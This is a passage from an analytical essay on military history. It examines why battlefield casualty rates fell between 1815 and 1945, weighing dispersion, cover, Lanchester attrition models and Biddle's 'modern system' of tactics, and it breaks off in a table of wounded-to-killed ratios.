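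In the early records, commanders exaggerated enemy strength and losses and played down their own. Later historians also interpreted the same reports differently. HERO suspected that Dodge had calculated his averages from Civil War statistics and only then found that they fit earlier battles.

### How firm is the decline?

The daily casualty rate fell too far between the Napoleonic Wars and the Second World War for these problems to account for the whole decline. Forces of 60,000 to 100,000 men lost about 12% in a hard-fought battle of Dodge's period, while an American corps of 90,000 in the Second World War lost about 0.4% on a day of engagement. This thirtyfold difference certainly overstates the fall, because the corps had many more people in the rear and not all its days in action were hard-fought. But even if only one in five of its soldiers had been within the enemy's reach, and those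 soldiers had taken all the losses, their rate would have been 2% a day, a sixth of the earlier figure.

One well-documented case suggests a similar decline. The 117th Infantry Regiment began the week of the Battle of Mortain, in Normandy in August 1944, with 2,612 officers and men and had 323 battle casualties, or 12% in seven days and 1.8% a day. A regiment is small and nearly all infantry, both of which should have raised its casualty rate. Yet it took a week to lose the share that a large army of Dodge's period would have lost in a single battle. A tenfold fall in the daily rate is a reasonable guess, but the evidence doesn't support an exact number.

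It is much less clear that the worst days became milder. The heavily engaged American units of 1918 and 1944 lost around a fifth of their men in a day, and British divisions on the first day of the Somme lost a far larger share. But a whole army no longer suffered losses at that rate on the same day.

The evidence that casualty rates fell before 1815 is weak. Lawrence found almost no decline, victors' losses did not fall, and larger armies and the capture of prisoners could explain much of the drop among the defeated. Good evidence shows that rates did not rise in comparable fighting after 1945, and some evidence suggests that they fell further. The strong version of Dupuy's claim, that casualty rates fell, therefore holds from 1815 to 1945, when firepower grew fastest, but this covers only about 130 years of the four centuries he described.

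### Safer days and longer campaigns

A soldier cares about the chance of getting through the war, and that depends on how many days of fighting there are. If the daily loss rate is *p* and the soldier fights for *n* days, the chance of becoming a casualty at some point is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A soldier whose daily risk is lower can still be more likely to become a casualty if he spends more days in combat. For example, if a soldier fights in three one-day battles and his army loses 15% of its men in each, his chance of coming through unhurt is 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 61%, so his chance of becoming a casualty is 39%. A later soldier who spends 200 days in the line at a daily risk of 0.3% has a 45% chance of becoming a casualty, even though his daily risk is one-fiftieth as high. His total risk passes the earlier soldier's after about 162 days. Both calculations assume that the risk is the same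 each day and for everyone in the army.

For American forces, Dupuy and colleagues give both the share of a force lost in a day of battle and the share of combat troops in the theatre lost in a year. Dividing the yearly figure by the daily one gives a rough estimate of how many full days of battle those troops fought each year.

| War | Lost in a day of battle | Lost in a year | Implied days of battle a year |
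|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican-American War | 8.0% | 9.9% | 1.2 |
| American Civil War | 13.0% | 24.3% | 1.9 |
| First World War | 4.0% | 52.9% | 13 |
| Second World War | 1.2% | 17.8% | 15 |
| Korean War | 0.9% | 14.7% | 16 |

The last column is approximate, because troops also suffered losses between battles and the units in the first column differ in size. The First World War figure is also an annual rate projected from six months of fighting in 1918. But the main change is clear. The casualty rate per day of battle in 1918 was less than a third of the Civil War rate, but there were about seven times as many days of battle in a year, so the yearly loss more than doubled.

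In the Second World War, the daily rate fell far enough to lower the yearly rate too, at least for Americans. German losses hardly changed, at 47% a year in the first war and 45% in the second. On the Eastern Front, Dupuy and colleagues estimate that the Russian army's losses on a day of battle fell from 6% in the first war to 3.5% in the second, while its losses in a year rose from 63% of its average strength to 88%.

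## How do dispersion and cover cut losses?

A shell that lands at random can hurt only the people who happen to be near it. The average number it catches is:

people caught per shell = area of the burst × people per unit of ground

The calculation assumes that gunners fire French 75mm shells at random into a sector where 100,000 men are evenly spread, and that each shell's burst covers 2,700 square feet. The densities below come from the Historical Evaluation and Research Organization (HERO), which estimated how much ground a force of that size occupied in four wars.

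| Troops | People per square mile | Caught per shell | Shells per person caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packed as the index assumes | 7 million | 675 | – |
| Napoleonic Wars | 12,400 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| American Civil War | 9,750 | 0.94 | 1.1 |
| First World War | 714 | 0.07 | 14 |
| Second World War | 58 | 0.006 | 178 |

The figure of 675 reflects only the imaginary crowd that the index assumes. The drop of about 200-fold, from 1.2 to 0.006, came from forces of the same size spreading over more ground.

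For random fire, the share of a force that gets hit doesn't depend on how many people are in it:

share hit ≈ total area of all the bursts ÷ area the force occupies

Ten thousand of these shells together cover slightly less than one square mile. They would hit about 12% of a Napoleonic army spread over 8 square miles, 0.7% of a First World War corps spread over 140 square miles, and 0.06% of a Second World War corps spread over 1,727 square miles.

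Troops were not in fact spread evenly. Napoleonic troops stood in dense blocks with wide gaps between them. That would not change the average if shells fell at random, but gunners could see the blocks and fired at them. For the Second World War, assuming an even spread overstates the protection from dispersion, because soldiers were concentrated towards the front of the corps area, which was 45 miles deep. Dupuy gave the American 105mm howitzer an effective range of 12,000 yards, or just under seven miles, so similar enemy guns could not have reached most of that area. If half the corps was in the front seven miles, a shell landing there would catch about 0.018 people, which is three times the average in the table but still a small fraction of the Napoleonic figure.

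### Area fire and aimed fire

All of this describes area fire, which gunners spread over ground where the enemy may be. In aimed fire, they locate a target first. Combat models usually treat the two with different equations, known as Lanchester's laws after the British engineer Frederick Lanchester. Hartley and Kruse (1989), in *Historical Support for a Mixed Law Lanchestrian Attrition Model*, set them out for two sides with *x* and *y* people:

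- aimed fire: losses of side X per hour = D × *y*
- area fire: losses of side X per hour = D′ × *x* × *y*

With aimed fire, each shooter on side Y picks out a person and tries to hit him. D is the number he hits in an hour, and as long as he can find a target, it doesn't matter how many others there are. With area fire, losses also depend on *x*, because a shell is more likely to hit somebody when there are more people about. The geometry above shows what goes into the constant D′:

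D′ = shells per gun per hour × area of the burst ÷ area that side X occupies

The area that force X occupies appears in the equation for area fire but not in the one for aimed fire. For area fire, suppose ten guns each fire 60 shells an hour and each burst covers 250 square metres. For aimed fire, suppose 150 riflemen each hit one visible soldier an hour.

| Force under fire | Hit per hour by the guns | Hit per hour by the riflemen |
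|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people in 1 square kilometre | 150 | 150 |
| 1,000 people in 4 square kilometres | 38 | 150 |
| 500 people in 1 square kilometre | 75 | 150 |

Spreading a force over four times the ground cuts its losses to the guns by three-quarters but does not reduce its losses to the riflemen. Keeping half the force out of the area halves the number the guns hit, but each soldier who remains faces the same risk from the guns as before and twice the risk from the riflemen.

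Real rifle fire falls in between, since soldiers often shoot at a group rather than at one person. If men a foot and a half wide stand two feet apart, centre to centre, they fill 75% of their line, and a level shot that misses one man will probably hit another. At 15 feet apart, they fill only 10%. So spacing also gives some protection against bullets, until the enemy starts aiming at individuals.

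Dispersion also worked best against artillery, which became the main cause of casualties. HERO attributed 9% of Civil War casualties to cannon and 86% to small arms. For American forces in the Second World War, it attributed about 60% to high-explosive shells and 30% to bullets.

Lanchester's laws are useful for reasoning about dispersion and cover, but they describe actual battles poorly. Hartley and Kruse tested them on Helmbold's data from 175 land battles and the Battle of Britain, and neither law fit. The best match lay between the area-fire law and a third law, in which a side's losses depend even more strongly on its own numbers. This suggests that battles as a whole look more like area fire than aimed fire, but the data cover only the strengths at the start and end of each battle. Helmbold had fitted the same data with the aimed-fire law by letting each side's hitting rate vary with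 the initial force ratio, and Hartley and Kruse concede that these data can't distinguish the two approaches.

Daily records have not settled the matter either. Yigit reviews several studies of Second World War campaigns. One found that the area-fire law fitted the first ten days of the Ardennes campaign of 1944–45 best, while another found that no basic Lanchester law fitted the campaign as a whole. A study of the Battle of Kursk found that many versions of the laws fitted about equally well, but none of the basic ones fitted very well.

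### Cover, concealment and distance

Lawrence thought analysts should talk about "casualty reduction efforts" instead of dispersion alone. He listed three: dispersion, longer engagement ranges, and greater use of cover and concealment by individual soldiers.

Dispersion protects soldiers fully only when they are also concealed. Concealment turns aimed fire into area fire, because a gunner who can't see anyone has to shell the ground where people might be. Cover reduces the area in which a burst is dangerous. If a shell has to land within 270 square feet of ground to hurt a man in a foxhole, compared with 2,700 for a man without one, digging the foxhole protects him as much as spreading out over ten times the ground.

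Distance makes aimed shots less accurate and targets harder to find. HERO believed that the greater distance between armies in the Civil War kept rifles from causing as many casualties as their performance would suggest, and that battles dragged on. When attackers closed that distance in major assaults, as at Malvern Hill, Gettysburg and Cold Harbor, they lost its protection, and the defending artillery did terrible damage.

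Lawrence also tried to sketch how the parts fit together:

change in the chance of being hit = k₁ × change in dispersion + k₂ × change in cover and concealment + k₃ × change in range

He made dispersion depend on command and control, meaning a commander's ability to direct troops and learn what is happening to them. In his scheme, better command and control reduces losses indirectly, by letting an army spread out, and a dispersed army needs more command and control. Range depends on the weapons and on intelligence about the enemy. Better intelligence lets one side open fire from further away, which forces the other to hide better.

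Lawrence never estimated the constants, and the sum is probably the wrong form, because the geometry implies that the effects multiply. Halving both the density of troops and the dangerous area around each burst cuts losses to a quarter, but losses would still rise if the enemy fired ten times as many shells.

The Dupuy Institute quotes Dupuy's estimate that the defensive is stronger than the offensive by a factor of between about 1.3 and more than 3, depending on the terrain and the time available to prepare positions. This factor describes overall fighting strength, so it doesn't show what share of casualties cover prevents.

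### Did armies spread out in step with firepower?

HERO tried to answer this by comparing the ground that a force occupied with its total score on the lethality index. It took its premise from William Stewart, an American engineer officer, who had argued in 1960 that the enemy's firepower and mobility force an army to spread out, and that the army's own firepower and mobility allow it to.

| Force of 100,000 | Front × depth (miles) | Area (square miles) | Index (millions) | Area ÷ index | Hours for reserves to cross |
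|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Napoleonic Wars | 5.7 × 1.4 | 8.05 | 5.5 | 1.5 | 2.95 |
| American Civil War | 6.4 × 1.6 | 10.3 | 14.3 | 0.7 | 3.3 |
| First World War | 11 × 13 | 140 | 232.8 | 0.6 | 8.5 |
| Second World War | 38.4 × 45 | 1,727 | 1,280.5 | 1.35 | 3.9 |

HERO considered that tactics had suited the weapons in the Napoleonic Wars and the Second World War, when the ratio of area to index was just under 1.5. The ratio was well below 1 in the Civil War and the First World War, which HERO took as a sign that armies had not yet adapted their tactics to their weapons and were suffering more casualties as a result.

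It concluded from the table that a force should occupy at least as many square miles as its index in millions, and be compact enough for its reserves to reach any part of that area within about four hours.

The two rules conflict, and an army on foot in the First World War could not have obeyed both. Reserves that walk at two miles an hour, HERO's figure, cover eight miles in four hours. The largest rectangle with an eight-mile diagonal is a square of 32 square miles. That was plenty for a Napoleonic army, which needed 5.5 square miles, or a Civil War army, which needed 14.3, but a corps of 1918 needed 233. Trucks at 15 miles an hour raise the limit to 1,800 square miles, enough for the 1,281 that a Second World War corps needed. On this account, armies could not disperse properly against high explosive until they had motor transport. HERO itself thought slow reserves helped to explain why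 breakthroughs were so difficult in the First World War, and why a real one was so hard to stop.

Four data points are a very weak test of this explanation. HERO had already decided which armies had adapted before it calculated the ratios. The threshold of 1 is arbitrary, since it would change if HERO had measured in square kilometres, and any cut-off between 0.72 and 1.35 would sort the four wars the same way. HERO also accepted Stewart's areas for the world wars, even though its own estimate of the area of a Civil War army was very different from his.

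The ratio also depends on the index's arbitrary terms for speed and toughness. Without them, the Second World War total would fall by about half, and the ratio would rise to about 2.6 and no longer match the Napoleonic ratio. HERO also took the pattern as evidence that its index was sound, so it used the same four ratios to check the index and to judge the tactics.

### The correlation nobody has found

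HERO's own averages showed that Civil War armies lost almost the same share of their men as Napoleonic armies. If area relative to firepower determined losses, the Civil War share should have been about twice as large. HERO also plotted casualties from weapons in individual battles of the two periods against troop density, and the results were scattered and inconclusive.

Between the world wars, by contrast, Lawrence found that the number of soldiers per kilometre of front fell by a factor of only a little over 1.5, while losses fell much more (over threefold for the western Allies, by Dupuy's estimates). If armies also spread out in depth by the same factor, roughly as Dupuy assumed, the 1.5 is squared, but that gives only about 2.25. Lawrence did not think that squaring explained the whole difference. It cannot explain the fall in losses he found between the Napoleonic Wars and the Civil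 War, because spacing hardly changed.

Yigit reports a much larger increase in dispersion, because he measured area.

| War | Depth assumed | Ground per attacker | Ground per defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Napoleonic Wars | 2.5 km | 222 m² | 309 m² |
| American Civil War | 3 km | 296 m² | 352 m² |
| Franco-Prussian War | 4 km | 470 m² | 708 m² |
| First World War | 17.33 km | 2,897 m² | 5,355 m² |
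| Second World War | 57 km | 13,777 m² | 32,360 m² |
| Arab-Israeli War, 1973 | 57 km | 28,546 m² | 33,413 m² |

Yigit assumed the same depth for every battle in a war, whether the force was an army or a company. Ground per attacker rose 4.8-fold from the First World War to the Second, but the change in assumed depth accounts for a factor of 3.3. The remaining factor, about 1.4, is close to Lawrence's figure. HERO's areas have a similar weakness. They grew 215-fold between Napoleon's time and the Second World War, but the front widened less than sevenfold, and greater depth accounts for the rest. Most enemy guns could not reach much of that depth. Lawrence avoided using area partly because both troops and fire were concentrated towards the front.

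Yigit called dispersion the main reason for the fall in casualties, but his statistical test showed only that dispersion increased over time. In his figures, attackers stood closer together than defenders in all six wars, yet they usually lost a smaller share of their men, which doesn't fit a simple version of the theory. This could be because attackers had more guns and lost fewer men as prisoners, but it shows how easily other factors can outweigh spacing.

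Lawrence looked directly for a link between dispersion and casualties. He built a formula from the historical figures on dispersion and tested it against the casualty data, but found no fit. He tried the length of battles, then one-day battles alone, then other combinations. He also went through another analyst's work on the same database and asked a researcher at RAND whether anyone had found a correlation, but nobody had. Lawrence still suspected that lethality, the chance of being hit and casualties were related, but thought that finding the relationship would take better data and serious statistical work.

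This failure is only weak evidence against dispersion. Armies of the same period tended to stand at similar densities, which leaves little variation to measure. Commanders also have most reason to spread their troops out where they expect the heaviest fire, which would make dispersion look less protective than it is. The geometric argument for dispersion is still strong when fire really is unaimed. Without a measured effect, though, nobody can say confidently what share of casualties dispersion prevented, and modellers have had to guess. Lawrence, for example, mentions a colleague who multiplied losses by four when he applied a Second World War model to First World War battles, a figure he had chosen from experience.

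Lawrence suggested that armies dispersed roughly in line with firepower from 1815 to 1920, and then faster than firepower grew until the Second World War. But he explained that he often used "dispersion" to mean any reduction in the chance of being hit. He inferred much of that reduction from falling losses, so his conclusion can't prove what caused losses to fall.

### What dispersion costs

An army that spreads out becomes harder to command, and Yigit notes that there must be a limit beyond which its parts can no longer act together. A Napoleonic general could see much of an army on a front of less than six miles. The reserves of a Second World War corps might be 59 miles from where they were needed, almost 30 hours away on foot, so the corps depended on trucks and on communications good enough to direct them.

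Scattered units also find it harder to help each other, so an enemy can defeat them one at a time. When both sides shoot equally well, Lanchester's law for aimed fire implies that the difference between the squares of their numbers stays constant during the fight. If 1,000 soldiers meet 500 and fight to the finish, the larger side has √(1,000² − 500²), or 866, left. Suppose the smaller side has another 500 soldiers too far away to join in. The 866 survivors can attack them next and finish with 707. They have destroyed a force as large as their own original one and lost 293 people, whereas a single fight between all 1,000 on each side would have been even.

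Under the area-fire law, with equal hitting rates throughout, the attackers would lose one person for each one they hit, so they would gain nothing by fighting the enemy's two halves separately. Dispersion therefore protects least against aimed fire, the kind of fire that also does the most harm to a split force. Real soldiers rarely fight to the last man, but commanders have long tried to bring superior numbers against part of an enemy force for much the same reason.

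Dispersed forces have fewer troops nearby to replace casualties. The Dupuy Institute expects brigades and battalions to fight in spaces that corps and armies once filled. Total losses may be lower simply because fewer people are there, but small units lose a larger share of their soldiers each day. A commander who underestimated casualties would soon have gaps in the line.

Dispersing is hardest for attackers, because they usually have to concentrate somewhere to break through. In its 1962 and 1968 field manuals, the US Army told commanders to disperse so that a single nuclear strike could not destroy too much, but also to mass quickly at decisive points. A critic quoted by the Dupuy Institute said that officers repeated "dispersion", "flexibility" and "mobility" like a mantra without rigorously working out how to apply them on the battlefield.

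Armies can avoid part of this by concentrating fire instead of people. Guns with a range of several miles can stay far apart and still hit the same target. But holding a town or guarding a road still takes troops, and the Dupuy Institute points out that stabilisation and counterinsurgency require large numbers of them.

Casualty figures don't measure most of these disadvantages. Dupuy counted dispersion among the effects of firepower, alongside killing, disruption and suppression (keeping soldiers' heads down so that they can't move or shoot back). He thought these effects largely explained why real operations go more slowly than exercises. A deadlier weapon can therefore harm an army considerably without raising its daily loss rate, by forcing it to fight in small, scattered groups that take longer to achieve their objectives.

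## How did armies learn to disperse, and how long did it take?

By 1800, European infantry had fought in close lines for about two hundred years. Muskets were slow to load and inaccurate, so commanders got the most from them by packing men together to fire volleys, and officers could control a packed line by voice. HERO thought these tactics suited the musket well. But in 1849 the conical Minié bullet gave the infantry rifle about the same effective range as the smoothbore cannon of the day, and deadlier weapons followed. HERO judged that no army had tactics that fully suited the new weapons until 1918.

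### Thinner lines, 1861–1914

Both sides in the American Civil War still fought in lines. According to HERO, soldiers on broken ground often split into small groups on their own initiative and moved from cover to cover. Elsewhere, regiments still advanced one behind another, much as in Napoleon's day. Soldiers under fire therefore began to disperse within a few years of the rifle's arrival, long before their armies developed a system for it.

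Breech-loading rifles made attacks harder still, because defenders could reload lying down. Patrick Ferguson, a British major, invented a serviceable breech-loader in 1776, but the Prussian army was the first to issue one to all its infantry, in the 1840s. Muzzle-loaders did not really give way until Prussia beat Austria in 1866. In the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71, the Prussians gave up the close-order bayonet charge and sent men forward as skirmishers, much as the Americans had improvised a few years earlier. Throughout this period, up to the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, armies still thought in terms of lines, though looser ones, and HERO describes their dispersal as gradual and forced by firepower.

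In the Russo-Japanese War, Japanese infantry attacked trenches and machine guns and took many positions, with heavy losses. Many European officers concluded that determined infantry could still win this way. It may have encouraged them that the armies lost about the same share of their men per battle as in the American Civil War.

### The failures of 1914–16 and the German answer

The machine gun, the high-explosive shell, quick-firing artillery and the modern magazine rifle all appeared between 1883 and the mid-1890s. HERO judged that in 1914 the Germans only partly understood how machine guns, shells and earthworks could together help a defender, and that the Allies understood it even less. Three years of stalemate followed on the Western Front, in which the Allies launched five major offensives and the Germans one, nearly all of them frontal assaults behind enormous barrages.

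The first day of the Somme, 1 July 1916, gives some idea of how many casualties slow learning caused. The usual count of British casualties that day, which HERO rounded up, is 57,470, including 19,240 dead. By then the Minié bullet was 67 years old and the machine gun about 30.

Bad infantry tactics do not account for all of those deaths. Later historians have found that many battalions did not walk forward in the neat lines HERO described, and that they failed largely because British shelling had left German machine guns and wire intact. Looser formations might have saved thousands of men, but infantry in any formation would have suffered badly while the machine guns kept firing. The 19,240 deaths that day are therefore an upper limit on the number the delay caused, and the true number is probably much lower.

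The Germans were mostly defending, and they changed their defence first. In the winter of 1916–17 they began to thin out the front trench, scatter machine-gun posts over a deep belt of ground and hold reserves back for counterattacks. Attackers now had to cross more ground under fire from posts their artillery had not found. By the time they met fresh German troops, they were tired and often out of contact with their artillery.

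Both sides also looked for a way to attack. Britain and France built the tank but, according to HERO, did not change their tactics or organisation to suit it. The Germans largely overlooked the tank but did change their tactics and organisation. They formed small combat teams that could act on their own within a common plan. Within each team, one group pinned the defenders down with machine guns and mortars while another moved. In HERO's view this was the first system to make full use of automatic weapons and high explosive, and it produced major breakthroughs in 1918. German supply columns could not keep up with the advance, and the Allies soon copied the method and added tanks.

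### Why it took so long

HERO divided a weapon's history into three stages: invention, when there is a workable prototype; adoption, when an army buys the weapon; and assimilation, when the army has built tactics and organisation around it. HERO estimated that adoption came 15 to 20 years after invention, and assimilation about 20 years after adoption. It found that the lag before assimilation had hardly changed in a century, even though inventions were arriving faster.

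These figures are rough. HERO's summary gives 15 to 20 years as the time from invention to adoption, but its conclusions give the same range for the time between the end of a major war and the appearance of new weapons. Its own dates also show a wide spread.

| Weapon | First appeared | Year of full assimilation, by HERO's account | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conical rifle bullet | 1849 | 1918 | 69 |
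| Machine gun | 1880s | 1918 | 30–35 |
| Tank | 1916 | 1939–40 | 23–24 |
| Fighter-bomber | 1917 | 1939–40 | 22–23 |

The two lags together should come to 35 or 40 years. The machine gun took roughly that long, the tank took less time because armies bought it right away, and the rifle took nearly twice as long.

The delay was partly about money, because wars left large stocks of weapons that governments wanted to use up. HERO suggested that the Allies had helped the German army after 1918 by forcing it to scrap its old equipment. Senior officers had also built careers on the old methods, and in peacetime they had little reason to doubt them. An army may go a generation without a real test of new ideas, while doctors and engineers can test theirs every working day. A French officer commissioned in 1872 at age 21 would have been 63 before he faced a European enemy.

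HERO found three preconditions for assimilation: imaginative leaders who knew military affairs well, good coordination of a country's economic, scientific and military resources, and a chance to evaluate battle experience. It credited the Prussian and later German General Staff with systematically securing the first two, which let the army learn quickly from its own wars and those of others. HERO did not attribute this to any special German aptitude for fighting.

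HERO used a sharp fall in an army's own casualties as one test of whether it had assimilated a weapon, so it is partly circular to say that casualties fell because armies had assimilated their weapons. The argument needs a description of good tactics that doesn't depend on casualties.

More recent weapons have also matured slowly. Greenwood, a retired US Marine colonel, points out in *What Military Revolution?* that the laser-guided bombs the United States used in the Gulf War of 1991 had far more effect than about the same number used against North Vietnam nearly two decades earlier, in 1972.

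### Biddle's modern system

In *Military Power* (2004), the American political scientist Stephen Biddle supplied the kind of description that HERO's account lacked. He argued that by 1918 the armies on the Western Front had converged on one set of methods, which he called the modern system. For small units, it consists of cover, concealment, dispersion, suppression, independent manoeuvre and combined arms, in which infantry, artillery, tanks and other branches make up for one another's weaknesses. For whole campaigns, it consists of depth, reserves and what Biddle calls differential concentration, in which an attacker masses troops at one point and accepts risk elsewhere.

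These tactics depend on one another. Troops have to disperse before they can use much of the available cover. Ten soldiers sheltering in a ditch are still exposed when they run to the next one, so others fire at the enemy soldiers to keep them from shooting until the ten arrive. If rifles aren't enough, they need mortars, artillery or tanks. The squad's leader has to choose the ditch, because a colonel a mile away cannot see which one is safe.

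Defenders also hide and spread out. The attacker chooses where to strike, so he can usually outnumber them there at first. A deep defence makes him fight through one position after another while the defender's reserves move to the point of attack.

Biddle argues that this blunts firepower because weapons have become far more lethal against exposed targets but only somewhat more lethal against troops under cover. A tank gun with twice the range is no more dangerous to someone behind a hill. Each improvement in weapons therefore widens the gap between armies that have mastered the system and armies that have not. When both sides have mastered it, he expects results to change little over the decades.

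This would explain how the daily loss rate could fall while firepower rose, though Biddle was trying to explain more than loss rates. He judged armies by the ground they took or held, the losses on both sides and the time they needed.

The system is hard to master, and some of the reasons are political. Defence in depth means letting the enemy onto one's own territory, which voters and small states dislike. Forces trained to counterattack can look aggressive to neighbours. Junior leaders who think for themselves may worry a dictator, and class or ethnic divisions can destroy the trust officers need to delegate. Conscripts who serve briefly may never learn the skills, and a defence ministry may prefer to spend its money on equipment. An army that fails to learn the system is exposed to the full effect of modern weapons, even if it buys the same weapons as its enemy.

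### Three battles

Biddle chose his first two cases because theories based on equipment and numbers seem to predict the wrong result in both. When Operation Michael began on 21 March 1918, the Germans had very few tanks and only a modest advantage in numbers, and the trench stalemate had lasted more than three years. On those theories, the defence should have held. The Germans instead used the new assault methods to break through a shallow British defence, although they did not turn the breakthrough into a decisive victory. Biddle judged that neither fog nor the weight of the German attack was sufficient to explain the result.

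Operation Goodwood, in Normandy in July 1944, was close to the reverse. The British had massed tanks, heavy air support and superior numbers, but they sent their armour forward on a narrow front, exposed and poorly coordinated with other arms. The Germans had well-hidden positions arranged in depth and large reserves. The attack failed to break through. Historians have also blamed the quality of German tanks and argued about how much Montgomery, the British commander, meant to achieve, but Biddle did not think these explained the result.

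The two battles are more persuasive together than either is alone, because a theory that tanks and aircraft favour the attacker predicts the wrong outcome in both. But they are only two battles, and Biddle knew how they had ended when he chose them. The new tactics made an advance possible in Michael, but the Germans still suffered extremely heavy losses.

The third case is the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait. The coalition's loss rate was less than a tenth of Israel's in its famously one-sided victory of 1967. Biddle (1996), in *Victory Misunderstood*, argued that the two usual explanations, superior coalition technology and Iraqi weakness, multiplied each other's effects and that neither was enough alone. Many Iraqi units survived the bombing and some fought back, but they had prepared their positions badly and posted too few troops to warn of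 an attack. American thermal sights, guns and aircraft could exploit those mistakes in ways older weapons could not.

### Statistics and a simulated battle

Biddle also looked for the pattern in three datasets, covering wars, battles and military technology. Common measures of national strength, such as population and military spending, predicted winners little better than chance. His own theory passed most of its tests, at least in large part, while the theories based on numbers and technology failed most of theirs.

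These results are weaker than they seem, because none of the datasets records how well an army used cover, reserves or combined arms. Biddle had to infer this from indirect signs, including the nationality of the armies. His list of battles also appears to be the one Yigit used, so it has the same weaknesses.

The simulation provides more direct evidence. At 73 Easting, a tank battle in the Iraqi desert in February 1991, an American armoured force destroyed a much larger Iraqi one with almost no losses of its own. Biddle replayed the battle under different conditions, using a detailed reconstruction and a US military simulation called Janus. With the Iraqis' actual tactics, the Americans lost 2 armoured vehicles. When he corrected the Iraqi errors and left the American technology unchanged, the Americans lost 48.3. Correcting only one of the errors did not save the Iraqis.

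In another set of runs, Biddle kept the gap in skill but gave the Americans less advanced technology, and their losses rose about tenfold (Biddle 1997, *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*). So technology mattered a great deal, even in his own results.

The figure of 48.3 needs careful reading because Janus assumes that troops perform at an American standard unless the analyst adds errors. Biddle had added only two, badly prepared positions and poor warning. Without them, the simulated defenders were in effect American-quality troops with Iraqi equipment, and real Iraqi units could not have come close to that by digging better trenches. The simulation also depends on its designers' assumptions about what sensors can see and what guns can hit, and it covers only one battle in open desert.

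### Did technology matter more than Biddle allows?

Several critics thought so. Daryl Press argued that either the coalition's technology or its skill alone would have been enough for a one-sided victory. At Burqan, US Marines with older equipment repelled an Iraqi counterattack without loss, which suggested that skill was enough. At Wadi al Batin, Iraqi tanks fired on American M1A1s at very short range and, by Press's account, could not penetrate their armour, which suggested that technology was enough too.

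Biddle replied that Burqan was a poor test because the Marines were defending or meeting an enemy on the move, whereas most of the war's ground combat consisted of attacks on prepared positions. Such attacks normally cause the attacker much heavier losses. At Wadi al Batin, an Iraqi force with at least 76 T-72 tanks fired from stationary positions at point-blank range, and those tanks scored between four and eleven hits. The Iraqis still knocked out four M1A1s by hitting the thinner armour at the side or rear. A competent defender would have set up many more such shots.

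He also thought that Press had answered an easier question. Skill alone may produce a lopsided victory, as it did for Israel in 1967, but it does not explain a loss rate ten times lower than Israel's.

Biddle makes the stronger argument about the loss rate in this exchange, though his reply gives technology a large role. The Marines attacked prepared defences elsewhere with older equipment and suffered few losses, which he attributes partly to the advanced aircraft overhead. Dupuy likewise credited both airpower and the superior effectiveness of American troops, according to The Dupuy Institute. The main disagreement is about what the war implies for the future. If technology alone was enough to keep losses low, the same weapons should do nearly as well against anyone, but if it also needed Iraqi mistakes, a skilled enemy would inflict far heavier losses.

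### Does the theory explain too much?

A theory based on skill can explain nearly any defeat after the fact, because almost every defeated army did something badly. Biddle makes this easier by arguing that any one of several Iraqi errors was enough to make the coalition's weapons effective, and that partial improvement gains a defender little. When Press treated the short range at Wadi al Batin as a sign of competent defence, Biddle replied that range was only one part of skill and that the Iraqis had failed at gunnery, maintenance, fire control and coordination.

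The reply is reasonable, since an observer could have checked all of those things without knowing who won. An observer could also have checked the depth of a defence or the share of troops in reserve, and Biddle built such quantities into a formal model with definite predictions. But he never measures them in his statistical tests. In a stronger test, analysts would grade armies on their peacetime exercises and then predict the results of later wars.

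Biddle says much less about why some armies master the system and others don't. His list of political obstacles is plausible, but a forecaster in 1910 could not have used it to predict which army would learn first. He accepts that a weapon that could reliably find and destroy targets whatever their cover would overturn his theory, but in 2004 he saw nothing of the kind coming soon.

The evidence supports fairly well his narrower claim that hidden and dispersed troops suffer much less from modern weapons and that exposure has become more dangerous. His broader claim, that how armies fight explains victory better than their equipment or numbers do, is harder to test and less certain.

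### What adaptation required

Armies had decades to learn between the rifle and the machine gun, and again between the machine gun and the tank. They might not have that long between weapons that depend on AI. Even so, most of the useful change on the Western Front came in about two years, between 1916 and 1918, after half a century of slow progress. War can evidently make armies learn much faster, though with terrible loss of life. Greenwood cites a 1973 lecture in which the historian Michael Howard said that armed forces had certainly got their current doctrine wrong, and that what mattered was how quickly they could correct it when war came.

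Armies depended on feedback to correct their tactics. Officers could compare the number of men who did not return from an attack with the ground gained, and an army that tried something better could usually see the difference within weeks. In peacetime they had exercises, which HERO thought could not replace combat because nobody is in danger. But feedback can also mislead. European observers of the Russo-Japanese War saw real battles and drew a disastrous lesson from them. Greenwood also cites British tank doctrine before the Second World War as an example of a military innovation that left an army worse prepared.

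Dispersed soldiers also needed more training than men in a line, who mainly had to load, fire and stay put. HERO concluded that the individual soldier had become steadily more independent, and that armies had to develop initiative and judgement even in junior ranks. Dispersed soldiers needed ways to stay in touch with one another, too. Armies began using field telephones on a large scale in the First World War, mainly to direct artillery, but attacking troops soon outran the wires. A German team in 1918 could decide for itself where to go next, but often had no way to tell anyone behind it. Voice radio was primitive until the Second World War, when it became the main means of controlling mobile forces.

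Finally, armies needed ground to disperse into. Continuous trenches ran from the Swiss border to the sea, so armies on the Western Front could spread out only towards the rear. This was easier for the Germans because they were on French and Belgian soil. In early 1917 they gave up a large bulge of French territory to occupy a shorter and better-prepared line. A French government could hardly have ordered such a withdrawal so readily, and a small country with its capital close to the border would have found it harder still.

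## What else kept soldiers alive?

Dupuy's loss rate counts the wounded along with the dead, so medicine can't explain why it fell, though it may explain why fewer of the wounded died. The rate could have fallen for reasons that have little to do with dispersion. For example, more soldiers worked far from the front, and victors stopped slaughtering beaten armies.

### How many of those hit die?

The Historical Evaluation and Research Organization (HERO) used one ratio for every war from the sixteenth century to 1905, 1 killed for every 3.5 wounded. Its American samples have ratios of 1 to 5.24 for the First World War and 1 to 3.4 for the Second. Most of the apparent improvement in the First World War came from gas, which caused 24% of the American casualties in that sample but killed very few of them. If gas killed nobody on the battlefield, the ratio for all other weapons was about 1 to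 3.7.

*The association of state per capita income and military service deaths* gives 2.6 American wounded per death in Vietnam and 7.5 in Iraq. About 19% of the deaths in each war had causes other than enemy action, and excluding them raises the ratios to 3.2 and 9.3.

These two ratios still aren't comparable. The Vietnam ratio implies about 151,000 wounded, which is close to the official count of those who needed hospital care. Roughly 150,000 others had lighter wounds. The Iraq ratio includes light wounds, so the table gives the Vietnam ratio both with and without them.

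| Sample | Wounded per death | Share of those hit who died |
|---|---|---|
| Wars before 1914 (general rule) | 3.5 | 22% |
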